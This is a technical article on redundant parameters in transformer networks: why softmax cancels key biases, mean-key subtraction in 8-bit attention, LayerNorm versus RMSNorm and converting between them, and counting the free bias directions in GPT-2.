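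The average test loss of GPT-2 was 2.9251 with key biases and 2.9250 without them. For RoBERTa-base it was 5.8890 with them and 5.8909 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. The RoBERTa comparison is weak evidence because the model was still predicting poorly when training stopped (a loss of 5.89 is a perplexity of about 360).

Freezing the key biases also reduces the number of trainable parameters in bias-only fine-tuning. For BART-large, it removed 11.1 percent of them and changed the scores on a summarization task by only 0.01 points. This percentage follows from the architecture: one encoder layer and one decoder layer together have 27d bias parameters, where d is the model's width, and 3d of these are key biases. In RoBERTa, the reduction was under 2 percent because fine-tuning for classification also trains a much larger output layer.

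### Heads in which the key bias matters

RoBERTa, BART and GPT-2 add position information to the vectors at the input, so b_K adds the same number to every score of a query. Their scores then go into a softmax unaltered. The cancellation requires both conditions, and several newer designs violate one of them. The table applies these designs to the example with q = (1, 1) and the key bias (3, −1).

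| Attention variant | Weights without key bias | Weights with key bias |
|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Rotary positions, 90° per position | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 0.002, 0.001, 0.997 |
| Normalized queries and keys | 0.591, 0.329, 0.080 | 0.468, 0.318, 0.214 |
| Extra term of 1 in the denominator | 0.610, 0.225, 0.083 | 0.657, 0.242, 0.089 |
| Sigmoid instead of softmax | 0.881, 0.731, 0.500 | 0.982, 0.953, 0.881 |
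| Scores capped at 5 | 0.645, 0.259, 0.096 | 0.564, 0.299, 0.136 |

Rotary position embeddings encode position by rotating the queries and keys. They split the coordinates into pairs and turn each pair at position t through an angle tθ, with a different speed θ for each pair. Rotations in a plane satisfy Rot(α)ᵀRot(β) = Rot(β − α), an identity that *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) uses in its proofs. If R_t rotates all pairs by their angles for position t, the score becomes

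sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ + b_Q)ᵀR_{j−i}(kⱼ + b_K)/√d.

The term qᵢᵀR_{j−i}b_K now depends on j. Each pair of coordinates contributes a cosine wave in the distance j − i, so the key bias adds more to a query's scores at some distances than at others. The term b_QᵀR_{j−i}b_K also varies with distance, but in the same way for every query. In the table, the query is at the last of three positions, and the key bias adds −2, −4 and 2 to its scores.

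The key bias is still nearly redundant in coordinate pairs that rotate slowly. With 64 coordinates and speeds that fall from 1 radian per position in powers of the common base 10,000, the slowest pair turns by less than 8 degrees over 1,000 positions. If the bias were added after the rotation, it would again shift all of a query's scores equally. The bias also remains redundant in designs that encode position by adding a number to each score, because that number doesn't change the terms containing b_K.

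Query-key normalization (QK-norm) divides each query and key by the root mean square of its coordinates and then applies a learned scale. If the key bias b_K is added before this division, its contribution to the score varies with j because each key has its own divisor. A very large bias then makes all the normalized keys nearly equal and the attention nearly uniform. A key bias added after the normalization would be redundant.

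In *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) study a version that also normalizes the values. They omit query and key biases from their formulas, reasoning that the softmax cancels the resulting terms or that constant directions in the input can reproduce them. With normalization after the linear layer, the softmax no longer cancels the key bias, but a constant direction can still reproduce it. If some fixed combination c·x equals 1 at every position, adding ucᵀ to W_K adds the vector u to every key, just as a bias would.

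Adding a term exp(c) to the softmax denominator, where c is a learned number, lets a query's attention weights sum to less than one. Adding κ to all of the query's scores then multiplies every exp(sᵢⱼ) by the same factor but leaves exp(c) unchanged. The ratios between the weights stay the same, but their total, σ(log Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) − c), changes. The key bias adds such a shift, κ = qᵢ·b_K/√d, so it can control how much each query attends in total. Raising c by κ would cancel the shift, but c is one number for the whole head and qᵢ·b_K differs between queries. Only the part b_Q·b_K/√d, which is the same for all queries, is redundant with c.

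Sigmoid attention gives each key a weight that depends only on its own score, so shifting the scores changes the weights. Soft-capping the scores also breaks the symmetry, as it does for output logits, though the cap of 5 in the table exaggerates the effect. With a cap of 50, the same key bias would lower the largest weight only from 0.665 to 0.664. Namazifar and colleagues leave open what the biases do in attention variants that replace the exponential with another function. The key bias will generally matter in those variants, because the cancellation depends on the exponential.

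Many current models have no key bias. Silverstein and colleagues name Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen as widely used open models without bias terms in their attention heads. The keys in these models can still share a vector, because W_K can produce one from a constant component of its input. Like a key bias, this vector doesn't change the softmax output.

### Subtracting the mean key before 8-bit attention

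Such a common vector does cause trouble in low-precision arithmetic. Some widely used graphics cards multiply matrices of 8-bit integers four times as fast as matrices of 16-bit numbers. To use this speed, software divides a block of numbers by a scale δ, equal to the largest absolute value in the block over 127, and rounds the results to integers. Suppose one coordinate of the keys varies between 9.9 and 10.1. Then δ is about 0.08, and every value of that coordinate rounds to one of the four integers from 124 to 127. If the software first subtracts 10, the values spread over the whole range from −127 to 127.

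Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *SageAttention*, found that each key in image and video models consisted of a large vector shared by all tokens plus a small token-specific signal. A separate scale for each coordinate would have helped, but the hardware sums the products over all coordinates before it can apply any scale. They instead subtracted the mean key k̄ = (1/N)Σⱼkⱼ from all N keys. This subtracts q·k̄/√d from every score of a query q, so the attention weights stay the same in exact arithmetic.

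The following results are for one scale per block of tokens:

| Model and measure | Full precision | 8-bit queries and keys | 8-bit with centred keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX, video (flow score, higher is better) | 3.768 | 2.014 | 3.718 |
| Unidiffuser, images (FID, lower is better) | 163.33 | 229.08 | 166.93 |
| UltraPixel, images (FID, lower is better) | 179.78 | 195.67 | 179.98 |
| TIMM, image classification (accuracy) | 84.79% | 84.18% | 84.76% |
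| Llama2, text (perplexity, lower is better) | 5.823 | 5.825 | 5.824 |

FID measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones. Centring recovers nearly all of the lost quality in the image and video models and slows attention by less than 0.2 percent. Llama2 had lost almost no quality to begin with. Zhang and colleagues also report that Llama2 does no better than random guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, when all the matrices in attention are 8-bit. Given the perplexities in the table, that failure probably comes mostly from the attention weights and values rather than from the keys.

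*SageAttention2* (2024) explains the benefit by modeling the activations as Gaussian, and finds that subtracting the mean reduces both their mean and their variance. But for N independent tokens, the variance falls by only a fraction 1/N, or 0.1 percent for 1,000 tokens, so nearly all of the gain must come from removing the common offset.

Subtracting any fixed vector from every key a query sees would preserve the attention weights. The mean is a good choice for narrowing the range. The software has to subtract it from the keys as they enter the dot product, after any rotation or normalization. In a head with a sigmoid, a cap or an extra term in the denominator, the software would also have to add q·k̄/√d back to the scores.

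The method also works in training. In *SageBwd*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 325-million-parameter Llama model on 78 billion tokens, using 8-bit precision for six of the seven matrix multiplications in attention. Training was stable only when the keys were centred, both with 260,000 tokens per step and with 2.1 million. With 260,000 tokens per step, 8-bit attention reached about the same loss as full precision (2.561 against 2.563), but with 2.1 million its loss was higher (2.640 against 2.586), even with centred keys.

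Centring the queries as well did not consistently help, and it requires more work. Subtracting the mean query μ removes μ·kⱼ from each score. Like b_Q·kⱼ, this term depends on j, so the software has to compute it separately and add it back.

The gradients show the same asymmetry between queries and keys. Up to the factor 1/√d, the gradient for query i is Σⱼ gᵢⱼkⱼ. Because Σⱼ gᵢⱼ = 0, subtracting the same vector from every key doesn't change it. The gradient for key j is Σᵢ gᵢⱼqᵢ, and Σᵢ gᵢⱼ need not be zero, so subtracting the same vector from every query can change it. Centred queries therefore need a correction term in the backward pass. Zhang and colleagues suggest in *SageBwd* that this term adds rounding noise, which may offset part of the benefit of the narrower range.

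## Mean subtraction in normalization layers

In 8-bit attention, software subtracts the mean key, which doesn't change the softmax output. Many networks also subtract a mean as part of the model, in their normalization layers. Parameter changes before such a layer don't affect its output if they only shift the mean, because the layer subtracts it. The centred vectors also lie in a space with one dimension fewer than they have coordinates, so the parameters after the layer can change in some directions without affecting the output.

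### LayerNorm in four steps

Layer normalization, or LayerNorm, takes a vector x with d coordinates and changes it in four steps:

1. Subtract the mean of the coordinates. In matrix form this is Px with P = I − (1/d)**11**ᵀ, the same kind of matrix that centred the softmax layer.
2. Divide by the standard deviation σ, which is the root mean square of the coordinates of Px.
3. Multiply each coordinate i by a trained gain γᵢ.
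4. Add a trained bias βᵢ.

In this example, the input x = (7, 1, 1, −1) has mean 2 and standard deviation 3. The layer's gains are (3, 3, 6, 1) and its biases are (1, 0, 0, 2).

| After step | Vector |
|---|---|
| 1. Subtract the mean | (5, −1, −1, −3) |
| 2. Divide by σ | (1.667, −0.333, −0.333, −1) |
| 3. Multiply by γ | (5, −1, −2, −1) |
| 4. Add β | (6, −1, −2, 1) |

Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, describe the first two steps geometrically. Subtracting the mean removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction, and dividing by σ rescales the result to length √d. After step 2, the vector therefore lies on a sphere inside the hyperplane of vectors whose entries sum to zero. The gains stretch this sphere into an ellipsoid, and the biases shift it. *Stability of Transformers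 under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the output always lies on such an ellipsoid.

### Shifts in the writing weights

Adding 10 to every coordinate of x gives (17, 11, 11, 9), with mean 12. Step 1 again produces (5, −1, −1, −3), so the later steps give the same result as before. In general, LN(x + k**1**) = LN(x) for every number k.

In the common pre-norm design of transformers, every part that reads the residual stream starts with a LayerNorm. Any part that writes to the stream can then add any multiple of **1** at any position without affecting the output. Suppose a writing matrix A maps m hidden values a to the stream and has a bias b. The change

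A → A + **1**vᵀ and b → b + c**1**

adds (v·a + c)**1** to the stream, which the next LayerNorm removes. This is the same change as in the last layer before a softmax, so it again has m + 1 free directions.

Each of the 12 layers in the smallest GPT-2 model has two writing matrices, one with 768 inputs and one with 3,072, both with biases. Each input and each bias adds one of these free directions, so the matrices and biases have 769 + 3,073 = 3,842 per layer, or 46,104 across the model. Each of the 1,024 position embeddings can also shift by its own multiple of **1**. The token embeddings can't, because GPT-2 reuses them as its output embedding matrix. Adding c**1** to a token's vector in that matrix changes the token's logit by c times the sum of the final LayerNorm's outputs, which is generally not zero.

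*Layer Normalization* (2016), which introduced the method, shows that when LayerNorm directly follows a linear layer, adding the same vector to every row of the weight matrix W doesn't change the normalized output. The paper calls this invariance to re-centring the weight matrix. *New Interpretations of Normalization Methods in Deep Learning* (2020) shows that LayerNorm in this position is equivalent to subtracting the mean row of W from every row and then normalizing the output. The subtraction makes the rows sum to zero, so it is sum-to-zero coding of the layer's weights.

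The symmetry can fail during training if the model uses dropout, which sets randomly chosen coordinates to zero. Many training recipes apply dropout to a block's output just before adding that output to the stream. This turns c**1** into a vector with some entries zero and the others equal, which subtracting the mean does not remove. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023) note in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* that the original Vision Transformer's recipe includes this dropout, while the recipe for DeiT, a later version, does not. Dropout is off after training, so a trained model has the symmetry in either case.

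### Shifts in the reading weights

Step 2 always produces a vector n whose coordinates sum to zero. Since yᵢ = γᵢnᵢ + βᵢ, undoing the last two steps gives

Σᵢ (yᵢ − βᵢ)/γᵢ = 0,

provided no gain is zero. The combination Σᵢ yᵢ/γᵢ therefore has the same value κ = Σᵢ βᵢ/γᵢ for every input. In the example, 1/γ = (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1), or (2, 2, 1, 6) after multiplying by 6 to avoid fractions. The dot product of this vector with the output (6, −1, −2, 1) is 12 − 2 − 2 + 6 = 14. The input (3, 3, 1, 1) gives the output (4, 3, −6, 1), and the dot product is again 8 + 6 − 6 + 6 = 14.

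A reading matrix W with bias b can use this constant. Adding (2, 2, 1, 6) to one of its rows raises that row's output by 14 on every input, and lowering the row's bias by 14 cancels the change. The general form is

W → W + u(1/γ)ᵀ and b → b − κu,

where u has one entry per row of W. There is one free direction for each output of the reading matrix.

Without a bias, the change to W alone leaves the network's output unchanged only if κ = 0 or a later step removes the offset. In a standard attention head, a constant offset in the keys acts like a key bias, so the softmax removes it. If κ is not zero, the combination (1/γ)·y/κ of LayerNorm outputs equals 1 at every position, so a key matrix without a bias can use it to produce the same effect as one.

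Unlike the writing-side shifts, these shifts depend on other parameters, γ and β. Moving along them can therefore change the loss's slopes with respect to γ and β, as with the biases of two stacked linear layers. If γ and β are first folded into W and b, the direction becomes the fixed vector **1**. Any constant can then be added to every entry in a row of the folded matrix without changing the output or adjusting the bias.

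The constant combination also means that the LayerNorm output has no variance along 1/γ. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, derives this direction as part of a theory of directions in which the Fisher information vanishes. (Fisher information measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to a change in its parameters.) The proof takes one line. If C is the covariance matrix of the output, then

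C(1/γ) = diag(γ) Cov(n) diag(γ)(1/γ) = diag(γ) Cov(n)**1** = 0,

because n always sums to zero.

Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, tested the prediction on nine LayerNorm models and five models with RMSNorm, which does not subtract a mean. They ran data through each model, found the direction in which the output of the final normalization layer varied least, and compared it with 1/γ. With random initial weights, the absolute cosine between the two was at least 0.9999 in all nine LayerNorm models. In the RMSNorm models it was at most 0.10, which they attribute to chance.

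This test checks a mathematical identity, so it was almost certain to pass, and Shirodkar and Narayanan themselves recommend the comparison as a check on the measurement procedure. With the usual initialization, all gains equal 1, so the test can't distinguish 1/γ from the all-ones direction, **1**. Trained models with unequal gains are more informative. In three vision models, the cosine between 1/γ and **1** was only 0.56, 0.045 and 0.007, yet the measured direction matched 1/γ to at least three decimals. At eight training checkpoints of the language model Pythia-1B, the measured direction's cosine with 1/γ stayed at 0.998 or above, while its cosine with **1** fell from 1.000 to 0.991.

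In the first block of Pythia-70M, they also found that the smallest eigenvalue of E[yyᵀ] was 0.00196 after training, while the value along 1/γ was 2.40. These values are easy to misread because E[yyᵀ] is computed without subtracting the means. The variance along 1/γ is zero, so the 2.40 can only be the square of the constant offset that β produces. A bias in the layer that reads y can absorb that offset exactly, whereas the small eigenvalue belongs to a direction that is only nearly flat, and only on the data used. The values therefore don't support their conclusion that training creates other dead directions about a thousand times flatter than 1/γ.

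The result matters for fine-tuning methods such as LoRA, which add a small number of trainable directions to a weight matrix. Shirodkar and Narayanan point out that a direction used on 1/γ can't respond to differences between inputs and can only learn a bias.

### BatchNorm, GroupNorm and RMSNorm

The shifts that leave a normalization layer's output unchanged depend on what the layer averages over. The table compares four kinds of normalization layer, each placed after a linear layer with m inputs, d outputs and a bias.

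| Normalization | What the mean covers | Free shifts before it | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchNorm | One output, across the examples in a batch | Any change to any bias | d |
| LayerNorm | All outputs for one example | One vector added to every row, one number to every bias | m + 1 |
| GroupNorm with G groups | The outputs in one group | The same, separately in each group | G(m + 1) |
| RMSNorm | No mean | None | 0 |

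Batch normalization (BatchNorm) computes a separate mean for each output, or channel. If a channel has values 1, 3 and 5 on three examples, a bias of 10 makes them 11, 13 and 15, but subtracting the mean gives −2, 0 and 2 with or without the bias. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) therefore omit the bias before the normalization and let the layer's own β replace it. When LayerNorm follows an ordinary linear layer, however, only the part of the bias common to all outputs is redundant, so a bias of (10, 0, 0, 0) changes the result.

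After training, BatchNorm subtracts a stored mean instead of the mean of the current batch. Changing the bias of the layer before it will then shift the output, unless the stored mean is changed by the same amount.

Ioffe and Szegedy also describe what goes wrong if the gradient calculation ignores the normalization. They take a layer that adds a bias b to its input u and subtracts the mean over the training data. If the update treats that mean as a fixed number, it finds a slope in b and changes b by some Δb. But the mean rises by Δb too, so

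u + (b + Δb) − E[u + (b + Δb)] = u + b − E[u + b].

If updates to the bias b ignore its effect on the mean, b grows without limit, because each update leaves the output and the loss unchanged and the next slope is the same. Suppose the slopes of the loss in the normalized values of three examples are −0.4, −0.1 and −0.1. An update that ignores the mean uses their sum, −0.6, and with a learning rate of 0.1 it raises b by 0.06 at every step. If nothing else changes, b has risen by 60 after 1,000 steps without reducing the loss. The correct calculation includes the effect of b on the mean, which subtracts the average slope from each of the three. This gives −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which sum to zero, so b does not change.

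The problem can get worse when the layer also divides by the standard deviation. In their first experiments, Ioffe and Szegedy saw the model blow up when they computed the normalization outside the gradient step. *Batch Renormalization* (2017) warns of the same problem when normalizing with moving averages during training. The bias can keep growing even though, as shown earlier, gradients have no component along a translation symmetry, because the update does not follow the true gradient.

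GroupNorm applies LayerNorm's normalization separately to each group of outputs, so LayerNorm is GroupNorm with one group. In image networks, the mean usually covers all positions in the image as well. A bias shared across the group still cancels because it adds the same amount at every position. Adding the same vector to every row of weights generally shifts the outputs by different amounts at different positions, so the shift no longer cancels.

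RMSNorm skips the mean subtraction in step 1 and divides x by its root mean square. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that RMSNorm keeps LayerNorm's invariance to rescaling but not its invariance to re-centring. For x = (7, 1, 1, −1), the output before the gain is (1.94, 0.28, 0.28, −0.28). Adding 10 to every coordinate of x changes it to (1.37, 0.89, 0.89, 0.73). RMSNorm also has no reading-side direction. Shirodkar and Narayanan prove this using inputs whose coordinates are independent and standard normal. The output covariance is then diag(γ)², which has no zero eigenvalue unless a gain is zero.

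Most current open-weight language models use RMSNorm, so they lack the symmetries of LayerNorm. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek among the RMSNorm families. Classical vision transformers use LayerNorm, and U-Net-based diffusion models use GroupNorm.

### Converting a LayerNorm model to RMSNorm

If x has mean zero, its standard deviation equals its root mean square, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same result. The writing-side symmetry makes it possible to give the whole residual stream mean zero without changing the model's function. For pre-norm transformers, Jiang and colleagues do this in three steps, after folding each LayerNorm's gain and bias into the linear layer that follows:

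1. Subtract the mean from the embeddings. When the input is a sum of token and position embeddings, each can be centred separately.
2. Replace each writing matrix A by PA and its bias b by Pb.
3. Replace every LayerNorm by RMSNorm.

The two models agree because the stream in the new model is Px wherever it is x in the old one. This is true at the start because of the first step. If it holds before a block, the block computes the same hidden values a as in the old model, since RMSNorm(Px) equals LN(x) without its gain and bias. The block then writes P(Aa + b) instead of Aa + b, so the new stream is again P times the old one. The same argument applies to every block up to the output.

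For example, suppose an embedding (4, 0, 2, −2) and a block output (3, 1, −1, 1) add up to the earlier vector (7, 1, 1, −1). Subtracting each one's mean gives (3, −1, 1, −3) and (2, 0, −2, 0), which add up to (5, −1, −1, −3). The root mean square of this sum is 3, which equals the standard deviation of (7, 1, 1, −1), and dividing the sum by 3 gives the result of step 2 in the earlier table.

The last coordinate of a centred vector is minus the sum of the others, so the stream can omit it. Jiang and colleagues use this to turn a LayerNorm transformer of width d into an equivalent one of width d − 1. The saving is small, and graphics cards often handle odd widths inefficiently.

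Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, extend the conversion to other architectures. Their algorithm checks where the input of each LayerNorm comes from. If it comes from a linear layer, centring that layer's weights is enough. A multiplication by a single number preserves a zero mean, and a sum has mean zero if all its parts do. A ReLU or a softmax in the path breaks the argument, although an explicit centring operation after it can sometimes restore it. With such additions where necessary, every LayerNorm in a pre-norm or post-norm transformer can be replaced. (In a post-norm model such as BERT, the LayerNorm comes after a block's output has joined the stream.)

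The conversion gives a modest speed gain. Guo and colleagues measured 2 to 12 percent less inference time across several language models. Jiang and colleagues found up to 10 percent in small models with the GPT-3 architecture, but in the larger ones normalization takes less than 1 percent of the time, so the gain can't exceed that. The conversion also helps with compression. SliceGPT shrinks language models by deleting rows and columns of their weight matrices, and Shirodkar and Narayanan describe how the method folds the mean subtraction into neighbouring weights. RMSNorm without a gain commutes with rotations, so SliceGPT can rotate the residual stream before reducing its dimension.

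The converted model computes the same function as the original but may not train the same way. Shifting a zero-mean stream by a small k**1** shifts RMSNorm's output by about k/σ in every coordinate. Reading weights with a component along **1** respond to this shift, so the loss can have a slope in a direction that was flat before. To keep training equivalent, Jiang and colleagues continue to update the original parameters and compute the centred ones from them at each step. Guo and colleagues build the centring into the layer, which projects the gradient in the same way. Both methods lose exact equivalence when dropout comes between the writing matrix and the stream, unless the result is centred again.

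### Is mean subtraction dispensable?

Gupta and colleagues argue that mean subtraction is redundant because hidden vectors are already almost orthogonal to the all-ones vector **1**. They passed one million tokens from Wikipedia through seven language models and measured the angle between **1** and the hidden vectors before normalization. The cosine of this angle is the mean of the coordinates divided by their root mean square, so the mean is zero when the angle is 90 degrees. The last two columns below are calculated from their angles and the models' widths.

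| Model | Normalization | Angle (mean ± standard deviation) | Cosine of the mean angle | Chance level 1/√d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 101.48° ± 3.20° | −0.199 | 0.025 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | LayerNorm | 89.63° ± 1.84° | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm | 89.88° ± 1.84° | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| GPT-J 6B | LayerNorm | 88.74° ± 1.68° | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-6.9B | LayerNorm | 89.27° ± 1.58° | 0.013 | 0.016 |
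| Llama-2-7B | RMSNorm | 89.47° ± 0.15° | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 90.01° ± 0.15° | 0.000 | 0.016 |

The chance level is the typical size of the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in d dimensions. All the models except GPT-2 XL have mean cosines around or below it. As Gupta and colleagues say, near-orthogonality is expected in so many dimensions, so these angles don't show that models specifically avoid the all-ones direction. Most other fixed directions would presumably give similar results. GPT-2 XL's mean cosine is about eight times the chance level, and the mean component accounts for about 4 percent of the squared length of its hidden vectors.

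The angles between independent random vectors of width 4,096 would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 degrees. The standard deviation is nearly twice that in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and only a sixth of it in the Llama models. The spread in the Llama models might be small because training suppresses the direction, or only because the hidden vectors share a large component and so make similar angles with any fixed vector.

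A more basic objection for the LayerNorm models is that the angle can change while the function the model computes stays the same. For example, adding a large multiple of **1** to one early writing bias in GPT-J would bring later hidden vectors close to the all-ones direction, and centring the writing weights of GPT-2 XL would make its angles exactly 90 degrees. Neither change would alter any output, so we can't tell from the angles whether a LayerNorm model needs its mean subtraction.

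They do matter if someone swaps LayerNorm for RMSNorm without centring any weights, but even then a small angle guarantees little. After folding, the reading weights can have a component of any size along **1**, because LayerNorm makes that component irrelevant. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so a large component would amplify it.

After training, mean subtraction is redundant in a stronger sense than Gupta and colleagues claim, because the conversion removes it exactly, whatever the angles. The division by σ is nonlinear, so no change of weights can absorb it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, nevertheless removed it from GPT-2 models by replacing σ with a constant in one layer after another while fine-tuning. Removing all the divisions at once broke the model beyond repair. With the gradual method, GPT-2 XL reached a loss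 of 2.505 on web text, against 2.480 for a copy fine-tuned for as long with LayerNorm in place, and longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

The conversion shows that an RMSNorm transformer with biases can compute everything that a LayerNorm transformer of the same width can, so any advantage of mean subtraction must arise during training. Large models can train well without it, as the Llama models did, though they might have done better with it. *Bug or Feature²* reports that Zhang and Sennrich, who introduced RMSNorm, found that mean subtraction contributed little to model quality.

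Guo and colleagues ran small comparisons that point weakly the other way. In simple networks trained on images, LayerNorm kept the length of the last layer's input in a narrower range than RMSNorm did. A small translation model also learned more slowly with RMSNorm. Two further tests gave these results:

| Test | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | RMSNorm with centred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, 100 classes (accuracy) | 57.27% | 57.08% | 57.77% |
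| Fine-tuning a 350-million-parameter language model (test loss) | 0.2553 | 0.2526 | 0.2430 |

LayerNorm and RMSNorm with centred weights would be the same model if the folding were exact, but dropout makes it inexact during training. Yet in both tests, the difference between these two is larger than the difference between LayerNorm and plain RMSNorm. The latter difference is therefore too small to show whether mean subtraction helps, and in the fine-tuning test plain RMSNorm did slightly better than LayerNorm.

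## Biases that neighbouring layers can absorb

The last step of LayerNorm adds a trained bias β, and the linear layer that follows adds its own bias. This second bias can offset any change in β, so together they have more parameters than they need. Attention and the embeddings contain similar redundancies.

### Moving a constant through a linear layer

If a network adds a constant vector c to x and then applies a linear layer, the result is

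W(x + c) + b = Wx + (b + Wc).

Setting c to zero and replacing b by b + Wc therefore leaves the output unchanged. More generally, we can add any vector δ to c and subtract Wδ from b without changing the output, which gives one free direction for each coordinate of c. These directions depend on W, as they did for the biases of two stacked linear layers.

A later bias can absorb a constant that has passed through any number of linear maps, but not one that has passed through a nonlinear function. Suppose a network adds c = 3 just before a ReLU. The output rises from 2 to 5 for x = 2 but from 0 to 2 for x = −1, and a later bias can't add a different amount for each input. The constant must also be the same for every input and position, and every layer that receives it needs a bias to absorb it.

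LayerNorm's β meets these conditions. In the earlier example, adding β = (1, 0, 0, 2) changed the layer's output from (5, −1, −2, −1) to (6, −1, −2, 1). A reading row (1, 2, 0, 1) with no bias gives 5 for this output. Without β, the row gives 2, and a bias of 1 + 2 = 3 makes up the difference for every input.

A LayerNorm before attention feeds the query, key and value projections, so we can fold its β into their biases by adding W_Qβ, W_Kβ and W_Vβ respectively. The softmax cancels the effect of W_Kβ, so β can influence which positions a head attends to only by shifting the queries.

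After attention, the block's multilayer perceptron (MLP) takes the stream as input. The attention output bias b_O and the MLP's output bias both add a constant to the stream, but they can't absorb each other because a normalization layer and the MLP's nonlinear function lie between them. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove the stronger statement that, for pre-norm blocks with RMSNorm, no change to the attention parameters can add the same nonzero vector to the block's output for every input.

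Their proof multiplies the block's input by a large factor. The normalization removes the factor, so the attention output stays the same, but it is now too small relative to the residual stream to affect the MLP. The change in attention must therefore add the whole constant by itself. At ordinary scales, that constant would then have to leave the MLP's output unchanged on every input, which they show is possible only if the output is the same for all inputs. LayerNorm allows one exception that their RMSNorm models lack. It removes multiples of the all-ones vector **1**, so adding c**1** to b_O adds exactly c**1** to the block's output.

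A constant vector added at the block's output can have a large effect. Gröger and colleagues trained one such vector per layer to adapt 18 language models to 17 tasks. Mean accuracy rose from 0.620 to 0.746, compared with 0.745 for rank-8 LoRA. An MLP output bias would be added at the same point, but none of the 18 models has one.

### From the value bias to the output bias

A value bias passes through attention unchanged because the weights αᵢⱼ of each query sum to one:

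Σⱼ αᵢⱼ(vⱼ + b_V) = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ + b_V.

The layer then multiplies each head's result by that head's part of the output matrix W_O and adds the products. The value biases contribute one constant to this total, the sum of W_O b_V over the heads, and b_O can absorb it. Namazifar and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large with random value biases. Subtracting the added constant from each b_O would have restored the original model, up to rounding.

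The value share of β can also move from b_V to b_O, so only the query share has to stay inside attention. This helps when a model has a β but no biases in its attention heads. For GPT-Neo, the folding code in the *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module of TransformerLens, a library for analysing transformers, creates query, key and value biases of zero so that they can receive β. Only the query bias is necessary if the attention output has a bias.

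The value bias is not redundant in attention variants whose weights do not sum to one. In the earlier example with an extra term in the softmax denominator, the weights 0.610, 0.225 and 0.083 sum to 0.918, so a value bias of 10 adds 9.18 to the head's output. This amount changes with the query. With sigmoid attention, the weights in the same example sum to 2.11. Dropout on the attention weights can also change their sum during training, so the symmetry may hold only after training.

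Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar (2025), in *BEFT*, also derive the equivalence of the value and output biases. They tested it by fine-tuning one or the other in the language model OPT-1.3B. Over five runs on the sentiment task SST-2, the average accuracy was 93.1 percent with value biases and 93.0 percent with output biases. Their derivation only turns a value bias into an output bias. The reverse requires solving W_O b_V = b_O, which is possible for every b_O only if the rows of W_O are linearly independent.

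Even where the two biases can express the same functions, they train differently. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to b_O, the gradient with respect to b_V is W_Oᵀg. A gradient step with learning rate η changes the constant in the attention output by −ηg when applied to b_O, but by −ηW_OW_Oᵀg when applied to b_V. In OPT-1.3B, the accuracies for a given random seed differed by up to 0.8 points, although run-to-run noise could also explain that.

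The value bias also shows that how far a parameter moves is a misleading measure of its importance. *BitFit* found that the query biases were among those that changed most during fine-tuning. But when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned only one kind of bias in BERT-base with little training data, the average GLUE score was 64.5 for value biases, 57.8 for query biases and 53.5 for key biases. The key biases can't change BERT's predictions, so 53.5 is presumably the score from training the new output layer alone. Huang and colleagues attribute the small gain from the query biases to sharp attention. If nearly all of a query's weight is on one position, small changes in the attention scores barely change the weights, whereas a value bias is added in full to the attention output.

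### Tied embeddings and learned positions

Adding the same vector v to every row of the output embedding matrix does not change the softmax output. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input embeddings (the two are "tied"), so this change also adds v to the residual stream at every position. The first LayerNorm removes v only if v is a multiple of **1**.

GPT-2's position embeddings solve this problem. The model adds a trained vector p for each position to the token's embedding e before any nonlinear step. If v is subtracted from all 1,024 position embeddings, the input to the first block is

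(e + v) + (p − v) = e + p,

as before. At the output, every logit rises by v·y, where y is the final LayerNorm's output, and the softmax removes the shift.

For example, suppose three tokens have embeddings (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, −1), and let v = (3, −1). The second token, at a position with embedding p = (1, 1), enters the stream as (2, 1). Adding v to the token embeddings and subtracting it from the position embeddings changes this token's embedding to (4, −1) and p to (−2, 2), which still add up to (2, 1). If the final vector is y = (1, 2), the logits change from (2, 1, 0) to (3, 2, 1), which give the same probabilities.

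If the input and output matrices were separate, we could move one vector between the token and position embeddings and shift the output rows by another, which would give 2d free directions. Tying the matrices forces the two vectors to be equal, which leaves d free directions.

Adding a vector v to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position embedding is a symmetry of the parameters only if the position embeddings are trainable. Rotary position embeddings add no vector to the stream, so there is nothing to subtract v from. In a tied model with rotary positions, adding v to every token embedding changes the input to the first normalization layer, and no later bias can undo that change.

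### Counting the free directions of GPT-2

The smallest GPT-2 model has width 768, 12 layers of 12 heads, an MLP width of 3,072 and a context of 1,024 positions. Its exact free directions follow from these numbers:

| Free directions | Per layer | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Key biases | 768 | 9,216 |
| Value biases, offset by the attention output bias | 768 | 9,216 |
| Biases of two LayerNorms, offset by the layers that read them | 1,536 | 18,432 |
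| Writing side: multiples of **1** added to the stream | 3,842 | 46,104 |
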